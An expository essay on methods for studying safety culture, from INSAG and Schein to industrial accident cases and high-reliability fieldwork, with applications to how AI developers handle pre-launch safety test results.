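# What interview and ethnographic studies of AI developers can reveal about safety culture

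## Safety culture and the ways to study it

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that shape how an organization treats danger. It shows most clearly when safety competes with another goal, such as meeting a launch date or lowering costs. For about four decades, researchers have used questionnaires, interviews and workplace observation to study it in nuclear plants, on oil platforms, in hospitals and on building sites. A smaller and newer set of studies applies the same methods to companies that develop artificial intelligence.

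Safety culture matters at frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) because they run many of the safety tests on their own models, and their own staff judge whether the results are good enough for release. Outsiders usually get a published summary, so they do not learn that someone ran a test twice or that staff disagreed about what counted as a pass.

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. Others then used it to mean different things, so the panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures safety issues at a nuclear plant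 come first and "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

INSAG also predicted that anyone who read a description of good safety culture would answer, "But this is what we do already". This has remained a problem for the field. Because attitudes are intangible, INSAG proposed inferring them from things an inspector can see.

In 1992 INSAG revised its account of Chernobyl. According to the IAEA, new Soviet studies led INSAG to put less weight on the operators' actions and more on the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. INSAG still blamed culture, but in more organizations. *much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes its finding of deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations". This matters when planning interviews, because the people who operate a system may not be the ones whose assumptions matter most.

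Under INSAG's definition, safety culture is a good thing that an organization either has or lacks. This conflicts with the way culture is usually studied. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, calls the marriage of safety and culture unhappy but prolific: anthropologists try to describe a culture without judging it, but nobody can be neutral about people getting hurt. The neutral sense, in which every organization has a safety culture and some have a dangerous one, suits interview research better because the researcher doesn't need to know in advance what a good one looks like.

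Some researchers would rather drop the term "safety culture" and study its parts separately. In *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture*, Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell (2025) complain that the field still has no agreed definition, and that a concept covering policies, attitudes, training and leadership stops meaning anything. Their complaint has force, because studies measure very different things under the same name. One study they cite scored companies on six facts from a corporate database, including whether the firm had a health and safety policy and a team to go with it. They ask whether the mere presence of a policy shows anything about culture. An ethnographer who spent a year on a building site would mean something entirely different by "safety culture".

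The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, a guide to safety culture for the offshore oil and gas industry, is less strict. It suggests that whether an assessment measures culture itself, or only things like communication and leadership, probably matters less than getting people to work on them. That may be enough for a company that wants to improve, but a reader who wants to know what a study found still has to check what it measured.

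### Schein's three layers

One way to check a study is to ask how deep into the culture it got. Schein (1983) distinguished three layers of culture in *Organizational Culture*, a working paper from MIT's business school. The surface layer consists of artifacts, which are everything a visitor can see or hear, from the office layout and public documents to the way people behave in meetings. Artifacts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. At an AI company, they include a published safety policy and the checklist that a team fills in before a launch. The second layer consists of espoused values, which are what people say they value and the reasons they give for what they do. These may be the real reasons, the ones people would like to have, or excuses they made up afterwards. The deepest layer consists of assumptions that members of the group no longer notice they hold. Schein thinks these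 do most to determine how people behave.

Assumptions begin as values. Somebody argues for a way of working, the group tries it, and it solves the problem so many times that people stop thinking of it as a choice. For example, a startup might argue over whether to release a product every six weeks, decide to do so, and survive because of it. Ten years later, a new employee who suggests skipping a release gets a blank look. Schein treats such reactions as data. When people refuse to discuss something, or think the person who raised it is ignorant or insane, a researcher has probably found an assumption. He adds that habits a group learned to avoid anxiety last longer than habits that solved a practical problem. People notice when a practical solution stops working, but they don't willingly test whether the thing they feared is still there.

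People cannot report an assumption they do not notice, so a researcher has to infer it. Guldenmund describes a procedure for doing this. The researcher collects artifacts and espoused values, looks for places where they contradict one another, and guesses at an assumption that would explain the pattern. The researcher then predicts a kind of situation in which that assumption should show, checks, and revises the guess, repeating these steps until new material adds nothing, a point called saturation. Guldenmund admits that the status of the result is unclear. A second researcher might follow the same procedure in the same company and arrive at a different theory, and Guldenmund knows of no validated instrument that can detect when a group's assumptions have changed.

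### Climate, and how many cultures a company has

Safety climate is a narrower idea than safety culture and refers to staff perceptions of how much safety is valued at a given moment. The National Academies describe it as a shared sense of what the organization "rewards, supports, and expects". Climate research grew out of social psychology and uses scales and large samples, while culture research grew out of anthropology and uses fieldwork. At least one scholar whom Guldenmund reviews suspects that the two concepts differ only in these origins and methods. Guldenmund treats climate as the visible expression of culture. He also proposes that any study relying only on questionnaires be counted as a study of climate, whatever its title, which would clarify much of the literature.

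Researchers also dispute whether a company has a single safety culture. Guldenmund borrows three positions from the organizational theorist Joanne Martin. On the integration view, the whole organization shares one culture. On the differentiation view, it has several subcultures. On the fragmentation view, people are so busy making sense of events that little stays fixed long enough to call a culture.

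The National Academies' account of offshore oil fits the differentiation view best. Within one company, the people who explore for oil may treat risk differently from the people who produce it. Engineers may have more in common with engineers elsewhere in the country than with their own managers. The contractor that owns a rig may shape its culture more than the multinational that hired the contractor. People higher in a company also think better of its safety culture, because bad news often doesn't reach them. So a study of twenty executives and a study of twenty engineers could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, even if both accurately reported what the interviewees believed.

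Schein advises identifying a group first, without reference to its culture, and then asking what culture it has. In his view, a group can have a culture only if its members have faced serious problems together, seen how their solutions turned out, and passed those solutions on to newcomers. A company's recently formed safety team might not have a culture in this sense.

### What each method can reach

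In a questionnaire, everyone answers the same questions, usually on a scale. It is quick, and a researcher can use it to compare departments or to follow one department over the years. It captures espoused values but, Guldenmund argues, nothing deeper. A score also doesn't show why people answered as they did. In a survey that he and a colleague ran at two service departments of a Dutch steel company, communication about safety scored highest. This looked like good news, but interviews revealed that the workers were fed up with hearing about safety.

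A semi-structured interview covers a fixed set of topics but leaves the interviewer free to follow up on answers. Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger (2020), in *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*, point out the advantage over a written survey, which can measure only what its designers thought to ask about. Interviews still collect experiences, opinions and motives rather than behavior, so Guldenmund classes interviews as evidence of espoused values too. Interviewees also forget things and show social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the speaker or the employer look good. They may hint at an assumption through a contradiction or a blank look, but the interviewer has to infer it.

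In ethnography, a researcher studies a group by spending extended time with its members, observing them and asking questions. Traditionally, this means taking part in the group's life for months or years, although *Combining ethnography and conversation analysis to explore interaction in dementia care settings* notes that many health researchers now make short or occasional visits instead. An ethnographer sees behavior directly, including behavior that nobody writes down, and can compare it with what people say. Of these methods, ethnography is the best for uncovering assumptions. Guldenmund describes two researchers who watched a Dutch dairy factory install a large new machine. According to the safety manuals, the company supervised any work that others did for it, but what happened during the installation did not match this. However, observation also introduces distortions. People may behave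 differently when watched, and an observer who gets too involved loses objectivity.

Grounded theory builds an explanation by alternating between collecting data and coding and comparing it. The researcher starts with no hypothesis to prove, and *Discriminating among grounded theory approaches* explains that analysis begins with the first few interviews. The method can help a researcher work from the two outer layers of culture towards the assumptions beneath, but only as far as the data allow. A theory based on interviews alone describes what people say until somebody checks it against what they do. Meijer, a researcher in Guldenmund's review, worked in a similar way at two Dutch construction companies. He combined observation, a diary and long interviews, listed telling statements, and discussed the list with a rather critical insider before formulating his theory.

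### Depth, time and cost

Even if ethnography gives the deepest view of safety culture, a company or regulator choosing a method also has to consider what it requires. The National Academies compare the methods by what each provides and what each requires.

| Method | What the assessors do | What they gain | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnography | Observe for a long period and question insiders who are willing to explain | High accuracy and insight, in skilled hands | Much time and money, a highly skilled outsider, uncertain benefits |
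| Episodic fieldwork | Visit alone or as a team, watch work, interview, read documents | Quicker results, and colleagues who can test one another's conclusions | Less chance of seeing what insiders take for granted |
| Document review | Read accident inquiries, near-miss reports, maintenance backlogs, training records | Lessons from many events | Missed weaknesses, if they wait for an accident to produce an inquiry |
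| Survey | Put standard questions to many staff | Fast, cheap, comparable scores, with anonymity | Differing readings of the questions, and poor candor where trust is low |
| Guided self-analysis | Help insiders examine their own culture in workshops | More depth than a survey for less labor than ethnography | A need for skilled facilitators, and for separate groups where trust is low |

Episodic fieldwork is a compromise, and probably the most that an outsider could expect from a company with secrets to protect. It loses less when the visitors know where to look. *The role of informal dimensions of safety in high-volume organisational routines* examined how British family doctors' practices handle test results. The researchers spent 24 months studying four practices, then one week at each of four more, where they concentrated on the safety-critical routines that the long phase had identified.

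A plan for Australian care homes, *Building a culture of safety in Australian residential aged care facilities*, uses survey results to help select eight homes. A researcher then spends 30 to 40 hours in each, with Schein's layers as a guide. Many fields never move from surveys to fieldwork. *Patient safety culture in care homes for older people*, a review of earlier research, found that nearly all the studies used surveys and none was ethnographic. Sherratt and colleagues suspect that ethnographic studies are rare because of the time and money they require.

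The National Academies recommend using a survey to raise questions, then interviews and observation to find out what the scores mean. Checking a finding against a different kind of evidence is called triangulation.

### A worrying result two days before a launch

Busetto and colleagues illustrate triangulation with a hospital that wants to find delays in its stroke treatment. The written procedures set out what staff should do, observers see what they do, and interviewers ask why the two differ. The same approach applies to a hypothetical case at an AI company.

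A team plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday an engineer runs a routine test and finds that the model gives dangerous instructions in 6 of 50 attempts, where the previous model gave none. The team meets, and the lead asks whether the test is faulty. Somebody rewords the prompts, runs the test again and gets 1 of 50. The team logs a known issue and releases the model on time.

A researcher who reviews the documents finds a completed checklist and a note about a low failure rate. If the team logged only the second run, the documents don't include the 6 from the first.

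Some weeks later, the company sends out its questionnaire. The engineer agrees with the statement "I feel able to raise safety concerns", truthfully, because she did raise one. She gives her manager four out of five for taking safety seriously. Whoever adds up several hundred such answers learns something about the safety climate and might notice that this team scores a little below its neighbors, but can't tell from the scores what happened on Tuesday.

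An interviewer who arrives a month after the launch has a better chance of learning about the episode. The engineer remembers it, but the model has now been in use for weeks without obvious harm, and she describes it as a false alarm. This is partly hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more foreseeable than it was. When the interviewer presses her, she says that she does not know what result would have delayed the launch, and that she stopped arguing because a partner company had tied an announcement to the date. An observer could not have seen that motive, and no survey designer would have thought to ask about it. In a separate interview, the team lead never mentions the partner and describes a company where anyone can stop a launch. Both accounts are espoused values, and the difference between them is a clue to the company's safety culture. In a guided workshop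 with the lead present, the engineer might well have kept quiet.

An observer at Tuesday's meeting writes down what happened in order. The team first asked whether the test was broken. They reran the bad result, but nobody proposed rerunning the good ones, and in eleven minutes no one mentioned moving the launch date. This suggests the team assumes that launch dates are fixed and that a bad result is a fault in the test until someone proves otherwise. One meeting cannot establish that. The observer would have to predict what the team will do with its next surprisingly good result, and be there to see it. Her presence may also have made the lead more careful, and she does not know of any private messages in which he settled the matter beforehand. A researcher doing episodic fieldwork, with only a week on site, would need luck to be there for the meeting.

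A researcher using grounded theory would treat this launch as one case among many. If interviews with other teams turned up the same habit of rerunning only the bad results, she would look for a team that did delay a launch and ask what was different there. Perhaps the engineer who found the problem also had the authority to stop the release, or nobody had announced the date yet. She would next interview people who could help her tell those two explanations apart.

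## Safety culture surveys compared with later accidents

If safety culture matters, organizations that score well on safety culture surveys should have fewer accidents than those that score badly. Researchers can seldom test this against serious accidents, because these are rare and hardly any organization surveys its staff just before one. The few recorded cases deserve a close look, since managers can easily take a good score as reassurance.

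### Snorre Alpha

In 2003 researchers surveyed safety culture on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 28 November 2004 the crew lost control of a well while pulling out a length of casing, the steel pipe that lines a well. The suction drew in gas from the reservoir. The gas leaked through a worn section of casing, came out at the seabed and could have ignited.

In 2009 Antonsen, a safety researcher, compared a safety culture survey, which staff had answered on five-point scales, with two investigations of a later blowout. According to Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, Antonsen concluded that the survey had little predictive value and that its results were the opposite of what the investigators found.

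The investigators' criticisms show where the two accounts conflicted. Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* lists the underlying causes that the operator, Statoil, identified in its own inquiry: people had planned the job badly, not appreciated the risk and not followed the company's governing documents. Statoil's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) summarizes a longer analysis, which added weaknesses in organization and management.

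Timing and a change of operator may explain some of the discrepancy. The blowout came about a year or more after the survey. Norsk Hydro took over the field in January 2000 and Statoil three years later, according to the company history site Equinor Industriminne. Staff who answered in 2003 may have been describing habits they had formed under an earlier operator.

The survey may also have been right about the crew, since a crew can be good at handling danger even when its company creates that danger. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) blames a culture of optimizing business performance for the conditions that led to the blowout, but credits the crew's imagination with saving the platform.

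Years later, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway investigated another Statoil well incident, on the rig Songa Endurance, and found faults in procedures, well barriers, risk assessment and expertise. Its report, *Statoil Troll Songa Endurance investigation of well control incident*, notes that these largely matched the faults found after Snorre Alpha and after a 2010 incident on another platform, Gullfaks C. Statoil may have had lasting weaknesses that the 2003 survey missed, or investigators may tend to find the same kinds of fault because they look for them each time.

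### A Dutch helicopter squadron

A five-point scale captures little detail, so Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues tested whether a fuller questionnaire would do better. In September 2013 they surveyed a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force, and 31 of its 76 pilots and crew members replied. The questionnaire had 28 items, each with five descriptions of behavior in random order. Respondents picked the description closest to their own workplace, without knowing that each one represented a level of a "culture ladder". From lowest to highest, the levels are pathological, where people break rules as long as nobody catches them, reactive, calculative, proactive, and generative, where safety is part of everything they do.

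In October a crew from the squadron came back from a training mission, and a marshaller directed them to a parking spot. They thought the spot was too small and decided to park on the other side of a helicopter already there. The marshaller left in irritation, and the crew taxied on without one. During a 270-degree turn, their rotor blades hit a light post.

An Air Force committee investigated without the researchers' involvement. Its report covered seven of the survey's nine topics. For each of the seven, the table shows the most common answer to one survey item beside something the committee reported.

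| Topic | Most popular answer in September | What the committee reported after October |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules | Crews can recognize when to doubt a rule (63%) | The crew used non-standard radio calls and turned left without the loadmaster's clearance |
| Authority to act | Everyone can judge safety and act on it (87%) | The crew rejected the marshaller's spot and carried on without a marshaller |
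| Mission and safety | Safety is part of every aspect of my job (52%) | Nobody wrote up the site inspection or saw the light posts as a risk |
| Openness | Sharing mistakes is standard procedure (50%) | The co-pilot saw the post and decided not to mention it |
| Own limitations | Watching one another for stress or fatigue is part of the job (73%) | The co-pilot was irritated and the crew distracted |
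| Lessons learned | Nothing changes after a safety report (39%) | Another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier |
| Causes of accidents | Investigations aim to understand and prevent (41%) | The crew could have identified the post as a risk |

The researchers conclude that the survey predicted safety outcomes inversely, because strengths in the survey were later found to be causes of the accident. This conclusion best fits the results on authority to act. Respondents said that crews used their own judgment, and the committee counted decisions the crew made this way among the causes. Even so, the survey had described the crew's behavior correctly. On openness and limitations, the crew did roughly the opposite of what respondents had described. On lessons learned, respondents had warned of a problem, and the earlier collision suggests they were right.

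The case shows that a mostly favorable survey can come a few weeks before an accident in which people behave quite differently from their answers. But "inversely" is too strong a word, because one accident in one squadron can't establish a correlation in either direction, and an inverse predictor would have been wrong about the weak spots too.

The researchers summarized each survey item by its most popular answer, because they took culture to be what most of a group shares. This left out some warning signs that a manager looking for trouble would want to know about. On one item, 38% chose the description in which a mission cannot succeed without an acceptable level of safety. Almost as many, 35%, chose one of two much worse descriptions, either that crews take more risks as memories of the last incident fade or that people would rather take a safety risk than cancel a training mission.

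The comparison also has a weakness. The researchers assigned each of the committee's findings to the rung of the ladder that fitted best. Under rule-breaking, four of the six findings only state rules, such as the minimum distance from obstacles. The other two report that the crew broke rules, but the researchers placed them on the calculative rung, where breaking rules is unacceptable. That placement reflects the committee's attitude to rules, and we learn little from it about the crew's. On openness, the researchers admit that the co-pilot may have seen no need to speak.

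### Questionnaires and interviews on the Norwegian railways

In the Norwegian and Dutch cases above, researchers compared a questionnaire with an investigation. Questionnaires can be compared with interviews in a study of the Norwegian National Rail Administration, which runs the country's rail infrastructure. The safety authority had made the Administration's license conditional on improving its safety management, including its culture, and the Administration hired the consultancy DNV to assess that culture in 2010 and 2011. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) reports that about three quarters of staff answered the first questionnaire and nearly 80% the second. DNV also held more than 200 interviews over the two rounds, with each interview lasting a little over an hour.

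On the questionnaires, employees gave the organization high marks for reporting incidents. In interviews, they said they reported broken equipment and incidents involving outside organizations, but not their own mistakes or those of colleagues. They saw reporting a colleague as bad form and feared punishment. A railway worker could have truthfully given reporting a high mark while thinking of faulty signals.

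Some questions in the managers' questionnaire contained the word "safety", and others asked about related matters without using it. Managers gave much higher and more uniform scores when the word was there. When DNV asked them why, a typical answer was that "our organisational reflexes kick in with a good score". One interviewee, asked what would cause the next big rail accident in Norway, answered that it "must be something induced by nature".

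DNV inferred from such answers that staff assumed, in Schein's sense, that the railway was safe because it had rules, procedures and barriers. As the first round of interviews was ending, a set of empty freight cars rolled out of a shunting yard in Oslo and down to the harbor, killing three people. A simple misunderstanding triggered the accident, and Rolfsen also points to various organizational causes.

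Rolfsen reports that the interviewers found complacency, but doesn't claim that they foresaw the runaway train. DNV delivered its report about five months after the accident, when its consultants knew what complacency could lead to, so hindsight may have influenced their findings. However, Rolfsen writes that the consultants formed their hypothesis very early in the study and analyzed each interview straight after holding it.

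In 2011, questionnaire scores rose on nearly every dimension. DNV doubted that the culture had changed, partly because most interviewees outside the management group struggled to name anything they now did differently. Reports had increased sharply, but mainly because the Administration had merged several sources into one database. The scores had also risen evenly across dimensions, although most of the effort had gone into learning from incidents. DNV concluded that staff were responding to managers' greater attention to safety.

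That reading is plausible, though DNV had expected no cultural change in so short a time and may have been quick to explain away signs of it. One of these signs came after a near miss in which two trains almost got clearance to meet head-on. Interviewees said that people would previously have blamed the controller. This time, people asked why the right procedure was scattered over several documents and why no technical barrier had caught the mistake.

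Rolfsen advises against ever assessing safety culture by questionnaire alone. He worked for a firm that sells assessments that include interviews, but his evidence on reporting is good, because people who admit to hiding mistakes have little to gain by making it up. The case for interviews here rests on those admissions and on the examples that interviewers could ask for, not on the accident.

The reflex the managers described might be just as strong at a frontier AI company that recruits people by telling them how much it cares about safety. Researchers there would probably get more useful answers if they left the word "safety" out of their questionnaire and asked, for instance, what happened the last time a test result threatened to delay a launch.

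### Warnings before Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Some assessments found serious safety problems before a disaster. In late 2004 the manager of BP's Texas City refinery asked consultants for the "brutal facts" about safety there. They surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and reported in January 2005. On 23 March an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) quotes the consultants' finding of "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Employees told the consultants that the company rewarded production and meeting the budget before anything else, and that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about a catastrophe. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* reports that workers in the survey ranked making money as management's highest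 priority and people as its lowest.

People wrote down these warnings two months before the explosion, so they can't be a product of hindsight. The refinery's leaders accepted the findings. Yet six days before the explosion, the manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". The assessment was good, but it didn't help much because the people who received it put more trust in injury rates, which had improved. According to the CSB, that improvement is why BP's executives did not intervene further.

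Deepwater Horizon is a similar case. Transocean, which owned the drilling rig, commissioned a confidential survey of its workers a few weeks before the explosion in April 2010. The New York Times obtained the results, and an excerpt published by the Society of Environmental Journalists describes workers who often saw unsafe behavior and feared reprisals if they reported mistakes. Some thought drilling took priority over planned maintenance.

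Given these cases, it is hard to argue that surveys always make a workplace look safer than it is. Confidentiality may have helped workers on the rig answer candidly, and the manager at Texas City had asked for bad news. But the refinery had also had deaths and major accidents in 2004, so the danger would have been easy for staff to notice. The consultants used both a survey and interviews, so we can't tell from their success which method worked.

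### Whether any method predicts accidents

All these comparisons are flawed because researchers and journalists looked back at an assessment only when an accident had followed it. The comparisons leave out squadrons that scored well and had no accident, and rigs where a survey found a frightened crew but no blowout followed. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether a bad score raises the chance of an accident, or by how much. Even an excellent squadron will occasionally have an accident, sometimes a month after a survey.

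Investigations are also an imperfect measure. Antonsen prefers them to surveys because an organization that has just had an accident is strongly motivated to find out why. But investigators know the outcome and look for faults. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues say they minimized hindsight bias by using every finding in the committee's report. That kept them from picking only the findings that suited them, but it couldn't remove any bias in the findings.

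Investigators can also blame culture too readily. The National Academies observe that inquiries into major disasters often name it as the cause. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, a 2015 article on Norwegian petroleum investigations, warns that this explanation may end the search for causes too early. An inquiry that stops at "poor culture" will almost certainly contradict an earlier favorable survey.

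Kongsvik and Aalberg, in *Exploring Organizational Safety Vulnerabilities on Naval Ships*, started from an accident. After the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with a tanker, an inquiry criticized the navy's safety competence, safety management and handling of conflicting goals. They used a survey of 9,344 people on Norwegian vessels to see whether naval crews differed from others on such points. Naval crews had less experience and less confidence that their colleagues could work safely, which fits the inquiry, but there were few other differences. A questionnaire can therefore pick up part of what an inquiry finds, but this study doesn't show that it could forecast an accident, because the researchers already knew which weaknesses to look for.

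The evidence is better for small accidents. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which Zohar found a link between safety climate and minor injuries at work. Minor injuries are common enough to count and compare across many groups. Texas City shows why the result may not apply to disasters. The CSB warns that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, because falls and cuts have different causes from explosions. A questionnaire might therefore predict minor injuries well without predicting explosions at all.

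None of this shows that interviews or observation would do better. A fair test would assess many similar workplaces, each with a questionnaire and separately with interviews or fieldwork, and have the assessors record their predictions in advance. Researchers would then count incidents in the same way at every workplace, including those that had none. None of the studies described here did this, and it may be impossible for catastrophes, because even a large sample would have too few of them. It would be more practical for assessors to predict near misses or serious breaches of procedure. At AI companies, they could predict how often a team ships a model with a fault that its own tests had already found.

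Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues suggest studying how people do their ordinary work, rather than writing a better questionnaire. They suggest looking especially at the routines people invent when their goals conflict and the manual doesn't help.

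## Long-term observation in hazardous workplaces

Researchers were studying ordinary work before Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues recommended it. Since the 1980s, a few have spent months or years around people who do dangerous jobs on aircraft carriers, in a town built around nuclear weapons research, at nuclear power plants and in university laboratories.

*Formal and Informal Safety Management*, by Mascini, Bacharias and Abaaziz, reviews an older study of power-line workers, along with similar studies. The linemen sometimes left off their safety goggles because, they said, goggles made it harder to see the live parts. They also skipped devices meant to shield them from the current, since fitting and removing these was risky too. Managers called them reckless. An observer can learn the workers' reasons, whereas a questionnaire about goggles would probably have recorded only a violation or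 a false claim to have worn them.

### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In the mid-1980s, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They were Todd La Porte, a political scientist; Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist; and Karlene Roberts, an organizational psychologist. They picked the US air traffic control system, a Californian electricity company and two Navy aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organizations. The term meant organizations that must perform well and safely to be allowed to keep operating, and that can't rely on trial and error because the first error might destroy them.

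Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, reconstructs how researchers worked aboard aircraft carriers. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time. They spread out around the ship, so one might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned how to launch and land aircraft from the tower. They typed up their notes every few hours if the pace allowed. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use early on, because you need to know roughly what is going on before you can write the questions.

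*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on a warship as surprisingly flat, although the ship was often as hierarchical as the researchers had expected. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop flight operations if he sees danger, without asking anyone first. Nobody punishes him if he is wrong, and his superiors often congratulate him in public if he is right. Officers from different units settle the next day's flying by arguing about it, and a senior officer gives an order only when they can't agree. Roberts calls the general pattern deference to expertise. In emergencies and busy periods, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank, and in quiet periods the hierarchy returns.

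The 1987 article gives no example of a junior sailor stopping operations, so this could be an espoused value, in Schein's sense, rather than something that happens. The evidence on radio traffic is better. The constant talk during landings at first sounded like chatter to the researchers. With experience, they realized that seasoned crew members hardly listened to the content and were waiting for anything that didn't fit. Up to a dozen people might monitor the radio this way while crews set the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, for each plane's weight and speed. An interviewer would have struggled to learn this because the crew took it for granted.

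The researchers were also present when the system came under strain. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's workup, the training period before a deployment. The crew had to finish training during a difficult ocean exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise. Officers and crew were openly unhappy with their performance. The crew still succeeded, but the referees had adapted their evaluation procedures to compensate, so someone who later read only the result might never have known about these problems.

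It isn't clear how far the carrier findings apply even to the group's other cases. Rochlin and colleagues point out that air traffic controllers stay well away from their limits, for example by keeping planes five miles apart, while carriers work close to theirs. Controllers also change jobs much less often than sailors. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a later case study of air traffic control, describes a gap between high-reliability theory and practice.

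### Weapons scientists at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had far less access. In the 1980s he was an antinuclear activist in San Francisco, and he debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had designed the neutron bomb and the warhead for the MX missile. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, the scientist impressed him so much that three years later, in 1987, he moved to Livermore to study the people who worked at the laboratory. He published *Nuclear Rites* in 1996 and was still working on the subject when Dreifus (2002) wrote *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*.

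Gusterson could not enter the classified areas where the designers worked, so he studied them from the town, seeking out informants among the scientists and talking to church leaders and protesters. He also studied the secrecy itself. Scientists couldn't take work home or talk in detail about a frustrating day, and if they left, they might not be able to show a new employer what they had done.

He found that the scientists were not afraid of the weapons they made. Three quarters were active Christians, and a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. He thought newcomers learned to think like weapons scientists at the laboratory, and he saw nuclear tests as rituals that turned beginners into full members. In a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, he writes that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". His theory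 is close to Schein's account of how a group passes on its assumptions. The campaign group also quotes an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement. The administrator had a simpler explanation for why people stayed, which was that most had just needed work and got an offer at good pay.

An argument during Gusterson's fieldwork shows the limits of studying a laboratory from outside. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he recalls that the laboratory wanted to keep exploding weapons because it could not otherwise be sure that old ones would still work. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer and the laboratory's only public dissenter, told Congress that experienced designers could vouch for the weapons and that the country could remanufacture them as they aged. Anyone in town could follow the dispute, but Gusterson could not directly observe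 how colleagues answered Kidder in classified meetings, or whether others there agreed with him. Some years later, Gusterson found that a proposed test ban had split the laboratory by age, with younger scientists more willing to rely on simulations.

*Nuclear Rites* is therefore good evidence about how people come to feel comfortable with dangerous work, but not about whether the designers did that work carefully, because Gusterson never saw them do it.

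### Nuclear power plants

Constance Perin, also an anthropologist, got inside nuclear plants. *Shouldering risks* starts with a recurring problem there. Experts watch constantly for signs of trouble, look for the causes and recommend changes. Then something else goes wrong, and it turns out that the changes didn't work or that nobody made them. Perin asks what in the industry's "culture of control" keeps well-meaning people from preventing this.

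According to a summary, *Shouldering Risks* draws on field studies at eleven plants and on interviews with about sixty experts about four fairly recent events at three American plants. The interviews took place after the events, so hindsight could have influenced the answers. The earlier fieldwork would have helped, because someone who has seen how a plant normally runs is better able to notice when an account of an event leaves something out.

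Because Perin concentrated on places where something had happened, her book can't show how much plants differ on ordinary days. Bourrier's own fieldwork is more useful for that. She studied five nuclear plants, including one from the Berkeley project, and found that workers at some often departed informally from official procedures, while workers at others seldom did. She attributes the difference to how each plant was organized. If she is right, a manager who sees frequent rule-breaking should examine the rules and staffing before blaming anyone's attitude.

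### University laboratories

In 2002 the sociologist Susan Silbey began following a large American research university as it built a new system for managing safety and environmental hazards in its laboratories. The project ran for ten years and involved two generations of doctoral students. Evans, Huising and Silbey explain in *Accounting for Accounts* that each student observed and interviewed people in one group, such as senior administrators, department managers or laboratory researchers.

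At several meetings with different groups, the fieldworkers heard that the dean of science had closed a laboratory because it kept failing safety inspections. They wrote down each version and where they had heard it, and traced the story back to the people in it. The dean had closed a laboratory some years earlier, when he was head of a department, but he had done so because the professor in charge had overspent his research accounts and ignored requests to stop.

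An interviewer who heard the story two or three times might well have reported that the university shut down unsafe laboratories. The fieldworkers learned that the story was false and that staff used it to warn one another to take the new rules seriously. Evans and colleagues also conclude that the university punished financial misconduct faster and more severely than safety violations, even though it spent heavily on safety. One closure is weak evidence for this conclusion, especially since the professor had ignored the warnings he was given.

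### Choosing reliable organizations, and liking them

The Berkeley group chose organizations that already looked reliable. Bourrier confirms that they did this deliberately and never meant to take a large sample and see which organizations qualified. They never counted NASA among the reliable organizations, for instance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field still choose cases by the outcome they want to explain. This is a serious weakness, because junior sailors may also be able to stop flight operations on ships with terrible records, and nobody checked. The group showed that a carrier can run this way and have few accidents, but they couldn't show that running this way prevents accidents.

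The researchers defend their choice of organizations by saying that most earlier research dealt with disasters and had led them to expect organizations like these to fail, so a few that didn't were worth explaining. I think most readers would accept that as a reason to study aircraft carriers, but it doesn't justify the way consultants and hospitals later turned the findings into a recipe. Bourrier says the researchers never intended this.

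The ships' reliability is also hard to judge. The Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing while the researchers were aboard in April 1987, which meant about a million settings of the arresting gear, and no recorded error in a setting had caused the loss of an aircraft. But crews didn't have to report errors that they caught in time, so the records don't show how often they came close to losing one. Rochlin and colleagues mention in a footnote that the ship had also recently run aground off San Diego, possibly in part because it was on an exercise that combined elements of two others.

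A good record can also end suddenly. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship and killed nine people. An article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) notes that the sonar operator and a technician did not question their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required it. It describes a culture that went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". Shared assumptions don't usually change that fast, so it seems likelier that the crew had always been inclined to defer to the captain, and that on most days this did no harm. A researcher who spent an uneventful week aboard could easily have missed this deference.

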